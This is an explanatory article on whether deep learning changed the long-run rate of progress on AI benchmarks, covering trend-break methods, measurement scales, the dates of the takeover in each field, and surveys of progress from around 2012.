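# Did deep learning change the long-run rate of progress on AI benchmarks?

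## What would it mean for deep learning to change a trend?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so that they learn from examples which properties of their data matter. Between about 2010 and 2018 it displaced older methods in speech recognition, image recognition, machine translation and the board game Go. Researchers in these fields were already running their systems on shared tests and publishing the scores. We can use those scores to examine whether progress sped up once deep learning arrived or continued at roughly the same pace.

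Older systems relied on features designed by people, which are measurements that a program computes from raw data. An engineer building an image recogniser might decide that the direction of the edges in each small patch mattered, write code to measure it, and pass the measurements to a fairly simple statistical classifier. The classifier learned only which combinations of measurements went with "dog". A deep network learns the measurements too. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and training adjusts the numbers in all the layers together, in small steps that reduce the errors on the training examples. This gives some reason to expect a changed trend. Hand-designed systems improved largely when someone thought of a better feature, whereas a deep network can also improve with more layers, more examples or more computing power. But the mechanism alone doesn't show whether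 deep learning brought a single gain or a faster rate of progress.

### Benchmarks and their scores

A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems over time. The record on a benchmark, also called the state of the art, is the best score that any system has reached by a given date.

The simplest score is the error rate, the share of test items that a system gets wrong. Speech recognition needs a variant because a system can substitute, leave out or insert words. Word error rate (WER) is the total number of these errors divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off now" and the transcript reads "turn lights of now", there is one omission and one substitution in five words, so the WER is 40 percent. Because insertions also count, a bad enough transcript can have a WER above 100 percent.

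Translation has no single right answer to count errors against. BLEU, a standard machine translation score, measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Even a flawless translation usually scores well below 100, because two good translators rarely choose the same words. A BLEU of 40 therefore doesn't mean that 60 percent of the words are wrong.

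For games, the usual measure is the Elo rating, which expresses playing strength through expected results. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre, Ed Felten explains that a player with a 100-point rating lead should score about 64 percent of the available game points. A 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one, and another 400 points multiply those odds by ten. Elo is therefore already a logarithmic scale, so a steady yearly gain in rating multiplies the odds by the same factor each year.

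### Level shifts and slope changes

One equation covers the ways in which a record might respond to a new method:

y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t)

Here y is the record at time t, on a scale where higher is better, and T is the breakpoint, the date when the trend may change. D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T on. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the yearly rate of progress before T, c is the size of any jump at T, and d is the change in the yearly rate after T, so the new rate is b + d.

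The equation comes from a standard method for judging whether a new policy or event changed a public-health outcome. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, fitted it to 190 published series. They extended the old line past T to estimate what would have happened without the interruption.

A level shift is a jump after which progress resumes at the old rate, so c is positive and d is zero. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, so d is not zero. The two can occur together. A jump can also be followed by slower progress than before, and the old trend line would then eventually catch up. A continuation means that c and d are both zero and the record has stayed on its earlier trend.

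Suppose a field's error rate starts at 40 percent and halves every four years, and a new method arrives in year 8. Let y count halvings of the error, so b is 0.25. The error rate then changes as follows.

| Year | Continuation | Level shift (c = 1) | Slope change (d = 0.25) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 9 | 8.4% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
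| 16 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% | 0.31% |

The level shift and the slope change give the same error rate in year 12, so only results from before and after that year can distinguish them. When a benchmark has only a handful of records, formal tests have little data for telling the two apart.

The extended line is also a weaker guide here than the equation suggests, because nobody knows what the older methods would have achieved with another ten years of work. They may have been close to their limits, in which case a record that stayed on its old line did so largely because of deep learning. An unchanged pace of progress therefore doesn't show that deep learning was unimportant.

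### The choice of scale

The answer can depend on which scale a researcher picks for y. Suppose a speech recogniser's word error rate halves every two years. The table shows log error, the logarithm of the error rate, as the number of halvings since the start. The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of words per error.

| Year | Raw error | Log error (halvings) | Reciprocal (words per error) |
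|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 5% | 3 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.5% | 4 | 40 |

Suppose we put a breakpoint at year 4. Raw error fell by 7.5 percentage points a year before it and about 1.9 a year after it, so progress slowed to a quarter of the old rate. Measured in words per error, progress sped up fourfold, from about 1.9 a year to 7.5. Measured in log error, the rate of progress didn't change, because error halved every two years throughout.

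Jumps also look different on different scales. Suppose a field cuts its error by a tenth every year, a new method suddenly halves it from 24 to 12 percent, and the yearly cuts of a tenth then resume. On log error, this is a pure level shift, with the same slope before and after. In raw error, the yearly gain drops from 2.4 points to 1.2, so progress seems to slow by half after the jump, while on the reciprocal scale the yearly gain doubles.

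Felten points out that exponentiating any measure that grows linearly makes it grow exponentially, and that taking logarithms does the reverse. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate a version of this problem in psychology with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 if it is 60 km/h. They restate a result that Geoff Loftus set out in 1978: if two effects differ in size but never cross over, some change of scale that preserves the order of the scores will remove the difference. No such change can remove a crossover. For benchmarks, this means that the size of the jump and the change in slope depend on the scale, but the takeover date, the year in which deep learning first held the record in a field, does not.

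The choice of scale still matters when comparing fields that adopted deep learning with fields that didn't. The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without deep learning, but trends that are parallel in raw numbers need not be parallel in logarithms. Deep learning was not assigned to research fields at random, and according to *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020), the assumption holds on every scale essentially only if one part of the population was treated as if at random and the rest would have had stable outcomes without treatment.

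People often prefer log error, mostly because it treats equal proportional cuts as equal, and halving the error rate is a comparable achievement at 40 percent and at 4 percent. Also, a falling straight line in raw error eventually drops below zero, which is impossible for an error rate, whereas a straight line in log error can continue indefinitely.

The other scales are also useful. Someone who pays people to correct transcripts cares about raw error, since the bill depends on the number of mistakes. The reciprocal of the error rate matters when a single mistake ruins a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that completes each step correctly with probability p. The number of steps it can chain together with a 50 percent chance of no mistake is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which for small errors is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Reducing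 the error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent is a small change on the raw scale, but it doubles the length of the task, from between 13 and 14 steps to about 27. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that the system never repairs a mistake. The language models that Sinha and colleagues tested became less accurate as the task went on, which violates the first assumption.

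A more radical objection is that none of these scales measures progress. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that slopes and bends in benchmark scores mean little unless the scores have natural units. Most benchmarks are collections of tasks that someone chose, and if many of the tasks are similarly difficult, a system's score will jump when it masters that difficulty. The essay objects less to measures such as Elo, whose units belong to the activity itself. Felten, replying to a reader of his post, also treats error rate in image recognition as a natural measure. A misheard word is a more natural unit than an exam mark, but someone still selected the recordings or pictures in the test set. Log error is a reasonable default, and a change of slope deserves more confidence if it also appears in raw error and its reciprocal.

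### Ceilings, replaced tests and records that only improve

Scores also have limits unrelated to the pace of research. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that mistakes in a test can keep scores below 100 percent, and that guessing raises the minimum, since random answers to four-option questions score 25 percent. In games, the limit is perfect play. Felten imagines a chess player who errs on 1 percent of moves in fifty-move games, and so plays about half of all games without a mistake. That player would take at least a quarter of the points from a perfect opponent, so perfect play is at most about 200 Elo points above the player's rating.

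A ceiling on benchmark scores can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose faulty answer keys add 2 points to every error rate in the invented speech series, so that it becomes 42, 22, 12, 7 and 4.5 percent. The system still halves its real errors every two years, but the first step now looks like 0.93 of a halving and the last like 0.64. Because the distortion grows as systems improve, it tends to hide a faster rate of progress in the years after a breakthrough.

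However, scores can plateau before they reach a benchmark's ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to permit. By their measure, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks are saturated. If the top scores are merely close together, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of method may end. They add that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. A flat record just before a takeover could therefore mean that either the benchmark or the existing methods had reached their limit.

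When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers usually move to a harder one, and error rates jump even though no system has got worse. Joining the two series requires systems that took both tests. Ho and colleagues do this across many systems and benchmarks by giving each system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. They assume that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty, then find the values that best fit all the results at once. This is a sensible way to build a long series, but the assumed shape of the curve helps determine the distances between systems, so the combined series still has the problem of scale.

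A benchmark record by definition never gets worse, so a lucky score stays in the series until someone beats it. If twenty systems each have a true error rate of 10 percent and make their mistakes independently on a test of 1,000 items, chance alone will put the best measured error rate at a little over 8 percent. More entrants therefore mean better records even when the typical system hasn't improved, and a method that draws newcomers into a field will improve its records somewhat for this reason. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, points out that frequent releases can also mechanically look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between records with a straight line.

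Records also leave out every method that isn't yet winning. A new approach may start far behind and improve twice as fast as the old one for years without affecting the record. When it overtakes the old one, the record starts rising faster, although neither method's rate of improvement has changed. If nobody submits the new approach to the benchmark until it is well ahead, the record jumps instead.

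### Why the answer matters for forecasting

The three candidate answers have different implications for forecasting. If deep learning continued the old trends, a forecaster could have extended a line through the earlier records without knowing what method would come next. If it caused level shifts, that forecast would be wrong by a fixed amount, and the forecaster could correct it by restarting the line from the new level at the old slope, while allowing for the chance of another jump. If it changed the slope, the error would grow each year, and the earlier records would be of little use for estimating the new rate.

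The same question has come up with reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found a one-off jump and a steeper trend on three of its four measures of capability, though other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line from September 2024, chosen because it was just before these models appeared, and its predictions for the following year were only slightly too low. A test that short can easily miss a change in slope, because the resulting error takes time to grow. In the invented field that began at 40 percent error, a forecaster who ignored a doubled slope would be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after one year and by a factor of four after eight.

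## When did deep learning take over in each field?

Deep learning took over at different times in different fields. People often date its start to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the annual contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That date fits image classification. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three leading neural network researchers, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, recalling that mainstream computer vision had largely given up on neural networks until that contest. But a neural network already held the record for reading handwritten digits in 1998, and a chess program with a hand-written evaluation of positions could still win the leading computer championship as late as mid-2020.

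The table gives three dates for each field. Some are judgement calls, especially in the last two columns, because fields have several benchmarks and many entries mix old and new methods.

| Field | First record held by a deep network | Most leading entries used one | Older methods left the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1998 (lost in 2002, regained in 2003) | about 2010 | 2011 |
| Speech recognition | 2009 on read sentences, 2011 on phone calls | 2013 | after 2014 |
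| Image classification | 2011 on traffic signs, 2012 on ImageNet | 2013 | 2013 |
| Language understanding | 2013 on sentiment | about 2016 | about 2017 |
| Translation | 2014 | 2016 | about 2017 |
| Go | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
| Chess | 2017 in a private match, 2019 in open competition | 2020 | 2020 |

### From digits to chess

The dates for digit recognition come mostly from *The MNIST Database*, where LeCun, Cortes and Burges list results on their test of 10,000 scanned digits. The best score from 1998 came from a group of convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image. Support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible gap, set a new record in 2002, and a convolutional network beat it the next year.

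Neural networks initially had only a small lead on MNIST, a test of handwritten digit recognition. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, listed a support vector machine and a 2003 neural network with 42 errors each, and concluded that the choice of classifier mattered less than how a system handled distorted digits. Keysers also cited a rule of thumb that a difference of more than 0.1 percentage points, or ten digits, may be significant. Neural networks passed that margin in 2011, when a committee of seven made 27 errors. Deng (2012), in *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*, wrote that neural networks tended to do significantly better than other classifiers.

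In speech recognition, deep learning set its first record with a network presented in 2009, which did only slightly better than the best single older system on TIMIT, a small benchmark of read sentences (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013, *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*). The larger gain came on recorded phone calls, where *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports a third fewer errors than a standard system. Even this only roughly matched the best that older methods could do. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) notes that a combination of several older systems, trained on nearly seven times as much speech, had almost exactly the same error rate.

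By 2013 deep networks were common in the yearly IWSLT evaluation, which tested speech recognisers on TED talks. *The UEDIN English ASR system for the IWSLT 2013 evaluation* (2013) and *The NICT ASR system for IWSLT 2013* (2013) describe entries that used them. *The 2013 KIT IWSLT speech-to-text systems for German and English* (2013) describes an entry that combined neural networks with the older statistical models, so competitive systems still used those models.

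Entrants to the ImageNet contest switched to deep learning much faster. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The vast majority of entries used one in 2013, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and nine teams beat AlexNet's winning score that year. A deep network had already won a different image contest the year before AlexNet's win. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reports that a Swiss program won a contest on German traffic signs, beating the best of 32 human participants. Object detection, which also requires locating the objects in an image, switched later than classification. The 2013 detection winner still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results.

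Older translation programs were phrase-based, meaning they collected likely translations of short word sequences and assembled them into a sentence. In late 2014, Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues at Stanford and Google reported the first fully neural system to beat the best phrase-based entry on that year's English–French test. Neural systems led in many of the language pairs at the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation, and by 2017 phrase-based entries were rarely competitive.

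Deep learning's takeover of Go is easier to date. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui in October 2015 and won nearly all its games against other programs. Rival programs added deep networks over the next year or so. Chess took longer. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the program Stockfish in 2017, in a private match whose conditions many chess programmers disputed, and the open-source network Leela Chess Zero won the main computer championship in 2019. Stockfish then regained the title with its hand-written evaluation and added a small neural network in August 2020.

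When deep learning took over in speech recognition, Go and chess, part of the older system survived in each. Go and chess programs still search through possible moves. Many record-setting speech recognisers kept the hidden Markov model, the older framework for handling time, until about 2019.

### Language understanding

Tests of language understanding include judging whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. Neural networks took over these tests, but at first they did not improve the scores dramatically. Early systems relied mostly on word vectors and recurrent networks. Word vectors represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time, updating a running summary as they go.

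In 2013 Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford used a related network, which combines words along the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree, to raise accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from about 80 to 85.4 percent. But when Samuel Bowman and colleagues released a large test of sentence inference in 2015, their recurrent network scored 77.6 percent, slightly below the 78.2 percent scored by their classifier with hand-designed features. Recurrent networks with better designs overtook that classifier within months, and from about 2016 they led most of the popular tests. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a 2017 survey by Eckersley and Nasser for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, still described most reading comprehension tests as unsolved, though it described progress as promising.

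The larger gains came from pretrained transformers. A transformer is a network that lets every word in a passage draw directly on every other word, instead of passing information along one step at a time. In pretraining, the network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of ordinary text, which needs no human labels. Researchers then adjust it to each task with a comparatively small labelled set. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, learned from about 3.3 billion words, and one of the tasks Google tested it on had only about 2,500 labelled examples.

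That task belonged to GLUE, a collection of language tests released in 2018. The BERT paper reported average scores of 71.0 for a recurrent network with pretrained word representations, 75.1 for OpenAI's first GPT model and 82.1 for BERT. By mid-2019 the best systems had passed GLUE's estimate of human performance, 87.1, and its creators had already released a harder successor.

The largest gains here came several years after deep learning took over. A forecaster who put a breakpoint at the first neural record, in 2013, would find five years of modest progress and would miss that a switch from one kind of deep learning to another caused the sudden improvement that followed.

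### What explains the order?

A cause can explain why some fields switched to deep learning before others only if it reached them at different times or some fields needed more of it.

The cluster of records from 2009 to 2012 fits well with when graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, became easier to use for other work. Until 2007, programmers had to recast other problems as graphics operations to run them on a GPU, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010). The paper's own digit record is unusually clear evidence that hardware mattered, because it used plain layered networks and a training algorithm that was already decades old. The best run took 114.5 hours on a GPU that made the main training steps about 40 times faster, so it would have taken around six months on an ordinary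 processor. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that hardware progress might matter more than better algorithms. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2021), Google's Jeff Dean estimated that neural networks had needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and that computers reached that level around 2008.

The new graphics cards were available to every field at once, so they can explain the order in which deep learning took over only if some problems needed bigger networks than others. Some evidence supports this. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a network with 60,000 parameters could already read digits well in 1998. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, though its design differed little from the networks of the 1990s, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out. Computing power also helps explain why BERT and AlphaZero came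 later, since both needed very large training runs.

Labelled data explains the timing well for images but less well in other fields. ImageNet, which appeared in 2009 and eventually grew to 14 million pictures, was far larger than earlier collections, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest three years after the collection's release. In speech, however, Seide and colleagues trained their network on the same standard 309 hours of phone calls as the older system it beat. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits hadn't grown since 1998 either, although Cireşan and colleagues added variety by distorting the training images afresh on every pass. Machine translation researchers had large collections of parallel text, such as parliamentary proceedings, long before 2014. Markoff also reports that Hinton's students used a relatively small data set to win a 2012 contest to predict which molecules might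 make useful drugs.

Another possibility is that deep learning arrived early where a network could replace one part of an existing system. Speech is the best example. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly pieces of speech sounds, and needs to know how probable the recorded sound x would be in each state s. Older systems estimated this with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves. A neural network estimates the reverse, the probability of each state given the sound, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

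p(x | s) = p(s | x) · p(x) / p(s)

Since p(x) is the same for every state, it doesn't affect which state fits best. Engineers could divide the network's output by how often each state occurs and leave the decoder, which searches for the most likely words, largely unchanged. The old system also supplied the training labels by marking which state went with each moment of the recordings.

This made the switch easy, but it doesn't explain when it happened. Hinton and colleagues recall that researchers had used small networks in the same role two decades earlier, with gains too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. Chess is a stronger counterexample, because it switched last even though its programs had a separate evaluation function that a network could replace. On ImageNet, AlexNet replaced both the hand-designed features and the classifier at once, yet most of the field followed within a year.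 Having a component that a network can replace seems to affect how hard the switch is more than the order in which fields switch.

In translation, networks could also serve as one component of an existing system, and in 2014 some teams were using them to rescore the output of phrase-based systems. To replace the whole system, researchers needed a way to turn a sentence of any length into one of a different length. The first neural translators compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and many lost accuracy on long sentences. Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced in September 2014, lets the network draw on the relevant source words as it produces each new word. Neural systems began winning public evaluations in 2015. Luong's team had set its 2014 record without attention, so attention wasn't necessary for the first win, but it probably sped up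 later progress.

The explanation that progress was waiting for an invention fits language understanding even better, since the large gains followed within months of the first pretrained transformers. But an invention that arrives just before a record may have been only one of several ways to reach it. The early speech networks also relied on a form of pretraining, in which each layer learned to model the patterns in the layer below before training with labels began. Many people credited this pretraining with the breakthrough, but Deng and colleagues later reported that it was unnecessary with enough labelled data, provided the starting values had a sensible scale.

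The quality of the older methods also affected when deep learning took over. Chess programs had been refined for decades and examined millions of positions a second, so a slow network had to judge positions much better to make up for searching fewer of them. Stockfish solved this partly by using a fast network, which after each move updates only the parts of its first layer that the move has changed.

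I would not want to rank these causes from seven fields, several of which borrowed methods from one another.

### Did perception come before symbols?

A simpler explanation for the order is that deep learning suits perception, where the input is a sound or an image, and struggles with symbols such as words and logical statements. Dean notes that early AI researchers took a symbolic approach to language because language is made of symbols. A reader of the Understanding AI essay who had spent more than 30 years on symbolic AI recalled never expecting neural networks to do more than recognize characters.

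The dates loosely support this. Deep learning took over digit, speech and image recognition first, while translation and the large gains in language understanding came later. In 2017, Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from plain-language descriptions a "very unsolved problem".

The exceptions are hard to reconcile with any stricter version of this pattern. The 2012 drug contest used descriptions of chemical structure, not images or sounds. Translation turns one string of symbols into another, and neural networks led in translation before they led in Go. Go and chess positions are also exact and symbolic, although a convolutional network can treat a board much like a small picture, which may have helped.

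The claim failed as a prediction about what deep learning could never do. The networks that eventually did well on language needed ways to connect distant words and a training task that could use unlabelled text, but not a separate system of symbolic rules. The same approach then extended to program code, and within a few years of Eckersley and Nasser's survey, language models were writing working programs from plain descriptions.

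## What did surveys of progress find just before the takeover?

In 2012 and 2013, while deep learning was taking over image and speech recognition, several researchers tried to measure how fast AI was improving. Most found slow or steady progress, and few noticed a change of pace. Their surveys show what people could conclude from the records before anyone knew how far deep learning would spread.

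*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) was the broadest survey. Grace was then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and wanted evidence on how quickly an AI system might improve its own software. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defined algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware. Several of the six domains had no data that met this definition.

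### Six domains

| Domain | What Grace measured | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | time to solve problems that recurred in competitions, 2007–2011 | about 19% less time a year on practical and handcrafted problems |
| Chess and Go | playing strength | about 50 Elo points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go |
| Factoring | size of the largest number factored | about 5.5 digits a year |
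| Physics simulation | effective speed | about as much from algorithms as from hardware |
| Operations research | time to solve practical optimisation problems | speed doubled every year in the best case |
| Machine learning | accuracy or error rate | steeply diminishing gains |

A satisfiability solver looks for a way to set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that the formula is true. Grace compared the fastest solution times for 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that had appeared in two consecutive competitions. Times fell by an average of 35 percent over two years, or 19 percent a year. They fell 13 percent a year between 2007 and 2009 and 36 percent a year between 2009 and 2011. The organisers changed computers in 2011, but Grace doubted that this explained the whole difference. On randomly generated problems, times fell 12 percent a year at the easier end and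 29 percent a year at the harder end. Grace's summary gives a range of 5 to 15 percent a year, which is lower than most of these figures.

The data on factoring go back further but are a worse measure of progress. The largest number that anyone had split into its prime factors grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. But the latest records also used about ten thousand times as much processor time as those in 1990, so Grace couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

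The measurements are cleaner for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, a developer of such software, reported tests of one program's versions from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 practical problems. The tests apparently all used the same hardware, so faster computers can't explain the gains. Speed roughly doubled every year, for a total gain of tens of thousands of times, although some versions gained more than five times as much as others. Linear programs have no whole-number requirement, and for one type of them Bixby's figures show a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms before 2004 and little afterwards.

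Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of total progress. This fits chess and Go, where hardware seemed to account for about half, but it fits other areas less well. Hardware made those linear programs 1,600 times faster and algorithms made them 3,300 times faster, so algorithms contributed slightly more on a logarithmic scale. Some simulations of magnetic materials gained seven orders of magnitude from algorithms between 1970 and 1995 and three from hardware, but that comparison comes from a report arguing for more investment in simulation. Grace didn't try to separate the two contributions for machine learning. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a page by a group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, repeats the 50 to 100 percent figure with "low confidence".

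Grace also found that improvement was mostly incremental, with fairly smooth curves on the scale of years. How smooth a curve looks depends partly on how many problems it averages. In a history of satisfiability solving by João Marques-Silva, one problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, so they aren't typical, but an average over hundreds of problems could easily hide a few jumps like this. Averaged ratings could also jump, as chess ratings did in 2008.

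### The machine learning chapter

One chapter of Grace's report covers speech, translation and vision. The table compares the end of each series with the first record a deep network held on a similar task.

| Series | Last data | First deep learning record |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, phone calls | 2004 | 2011 |
| Speech recognition, meetings | 2009 | about the same time or later |
| Parsing (finding a sentence's grammatical structure) | 2008 | mid-2010s |
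| Translation into English | 2009 | 2014 |
| Object recognition, PASCAL VOC | 2012 | 2013 |

Every series ended too early to show the effect of deep learning. For speech, Grace reprinted a graph from NIST, the US standards agency, with results up to 2009. But NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* shows that the agency last tested transcription of English phone calls in 2004 and used recordings of meetings from 2005 on. Deep networks were already improving phone-call transcription when Grace was writing, but the graph had no recent phone-call results to show this.

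The translation series has even less data. It compares the 2008 and 2009 BLEU scores of groups that entered both years' NIST evaluations. Most of the groups improved, but two years of scores are too few to show whether progress was slowing. The evidence for a slowdown came mainly from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who thought that language and vision software tended to plateau well below human ability. Davis recalled a translation researcher who had scored 37 BLEU points when competitors had 35. A colleague told Davis that a two-point gain was really hard to get.

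Grace summed up the chapter by saying that machine learning had made "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy". Steady progress on log error also looks like a slowdown when it is measured in percentage points. Grace knew this, and warned that progress which slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. For example, one more percentage point of accuracy arguably makes a translation program much more useful at 90 percent than at 30.

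Parsing is the only text series with enough numbers to check whether the slowdown depends on the scale. Reported accuracy rose from between 60 and 77 percent in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, but only to 93.2 percent by 2008. Even from the better 1989 score, the error rate more than halved in three years, from 23 to 10 percent, then fell by only about a third over the next 16 years, to 6.8 percent. Parsing therefore slowed on log error too, if the scores are comparable. However, the later scores aren't directly comparable, according to the textbook they come from, and the early systems faced different tests.

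Grace also reported two studies in which word error rates fell linearly as training data grew exponentially. The speech researcher Roger Moore extended this line in 2003 and calculated that transcription of news broadcasts would become perfect with between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training speech. His forecast depends heavily on fitting the line to raw error rates.

In vision, Grace wrote most about PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognising and locating everyday objects in photographs. Gains in locating objects were small in 2011, and some scores fell. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) describes the same plateau after 2010 and attributes it to hand-designed features reaching their limits. In November 2013, a month before Grace last revised the report, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) presented a detector built on a convolutional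 network. It scored 53.7 percent on the 2010 version of the test. Deformable part models, the standard older method, had reached 33.4 percent, according to *SLAM with Objects using a Nonparametric Pose Graph* (2017). Both scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

Grace did write that some vision tasks had recently seen faster progress. That remark seems to rest mainly on ImageNet, for which Grace's report gives two anecdotes but no series of results over time. One is a 2012 paper from Google that claimed a 70 percent relative improvement in sorting images into 20,000 categories, though accuracy was still only 15.8 percent. The other is an email from Yann LeCun about AlexNet's win, with an error rate of about 15 percent when everyone else had about 25 percent. Davis also mentioned Hinton's "startling" success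 but mistakenly placed it at the PASCAL VOC contest.

### Had speech recognition stalled?

In May 2010 the blogger Robert Fortner wrote that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001", and the economics blog EconLog (2010) relayed the claim. Jeff Atwood, a founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, took up the argument in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*. He wrote that accuracy was stuck at 80 percent despite huge increases in computing power, compared with 96 to 98 percent for people. *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called Fortner's post poorly informed.

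A reader of EconLog found that Fortner had made a simpler mistake, inferring that progress had stopped from a curve that had no data after 2002. The curve came from tests on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls. Another curve for conversational speech on the same graph continued to 2004 and still showed improvement.

Specialists were also pessimistic, and had better reasons. In *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010), Wegmann and Gillick of Nuance, a leading speech software company, put the error rate on natural conversation at around 15 percent. They wrote that recent gains, which came mostly from more recordings and better ways of training existing models, seemed to have slowed and might have "run their course".

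Wegmann and Gillick thought the fault might lie in the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that relates sounds to words. Hidden Markov models assume that, given the hidden states, each short slice of sound is statistically independent of the next, which is false for real speech. In earlier experiments they had generated artificial speech that obeyed the models' assumptions, and recognisers made very few errors on it. They concluded that better acoustic modelling could still bring large improvements. Deep networks later delivered these improvements, although at first they replaced only the Gaussian mixtures and kept the hidden Markov model.

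Every six years from 1997, Moore asked attendees at a speech recognition workshop to estimate when each of a list of scenarios would come true, such as software transcribing speech as accurately as an average person. The 1997 results were so negative that the attendees agreed not to publish them, for fear of how funders might react. In *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, Moore (2011) compared the first three surveys and found the future "generally no nearer" than before. The typical predicted wait for the original twelve scenarios had grown from 13 years in 1997 to 19 in 2009. In 2009, 29 percent of respondents thought that most recognisers would never completely abandon hidden Markov models.

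The next round was in 2015, after deep learning had taken over. Moore and Marxer report in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* that the typical wait fell to 10 years and that only 9 percent still thought most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models. They suggest that deep learning and the launch of Apple's assistant Siri in 2011 made researchers more confident. The survey is weak evidence of how much faster the technology was improving, because it had only 61 respondents and there is no way to separate the influence of deep learning from that of Siri.

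### Hanson's poll

In *AI Progress Estimate* (August 2012), Robin Hanson asked people with 20 years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered in that time, and whether progress had accelerated. Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, guessed 5 to 10 percent for probabilistic AI, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. Later that year, Melanie Mitchell estimated 5 percent for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan estimated 10 percent for knowledge representation. Neither had noticed any acceleration.

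Hanson kept adding answers until 2017. They ranged from less than 0.5 percent for explanations that people can understand to 20 percent for natural language processing. In constraint satisfaction, which includes many scheduling problems, programs had already passed human ability two decades earlier. A field that covers 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years would need 200 to 400 years to cover all of it at the same pace. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that this clashed with other surveys, in which researchers expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. One possible explanation was that Hanson's small sample happened to include slow subfields.

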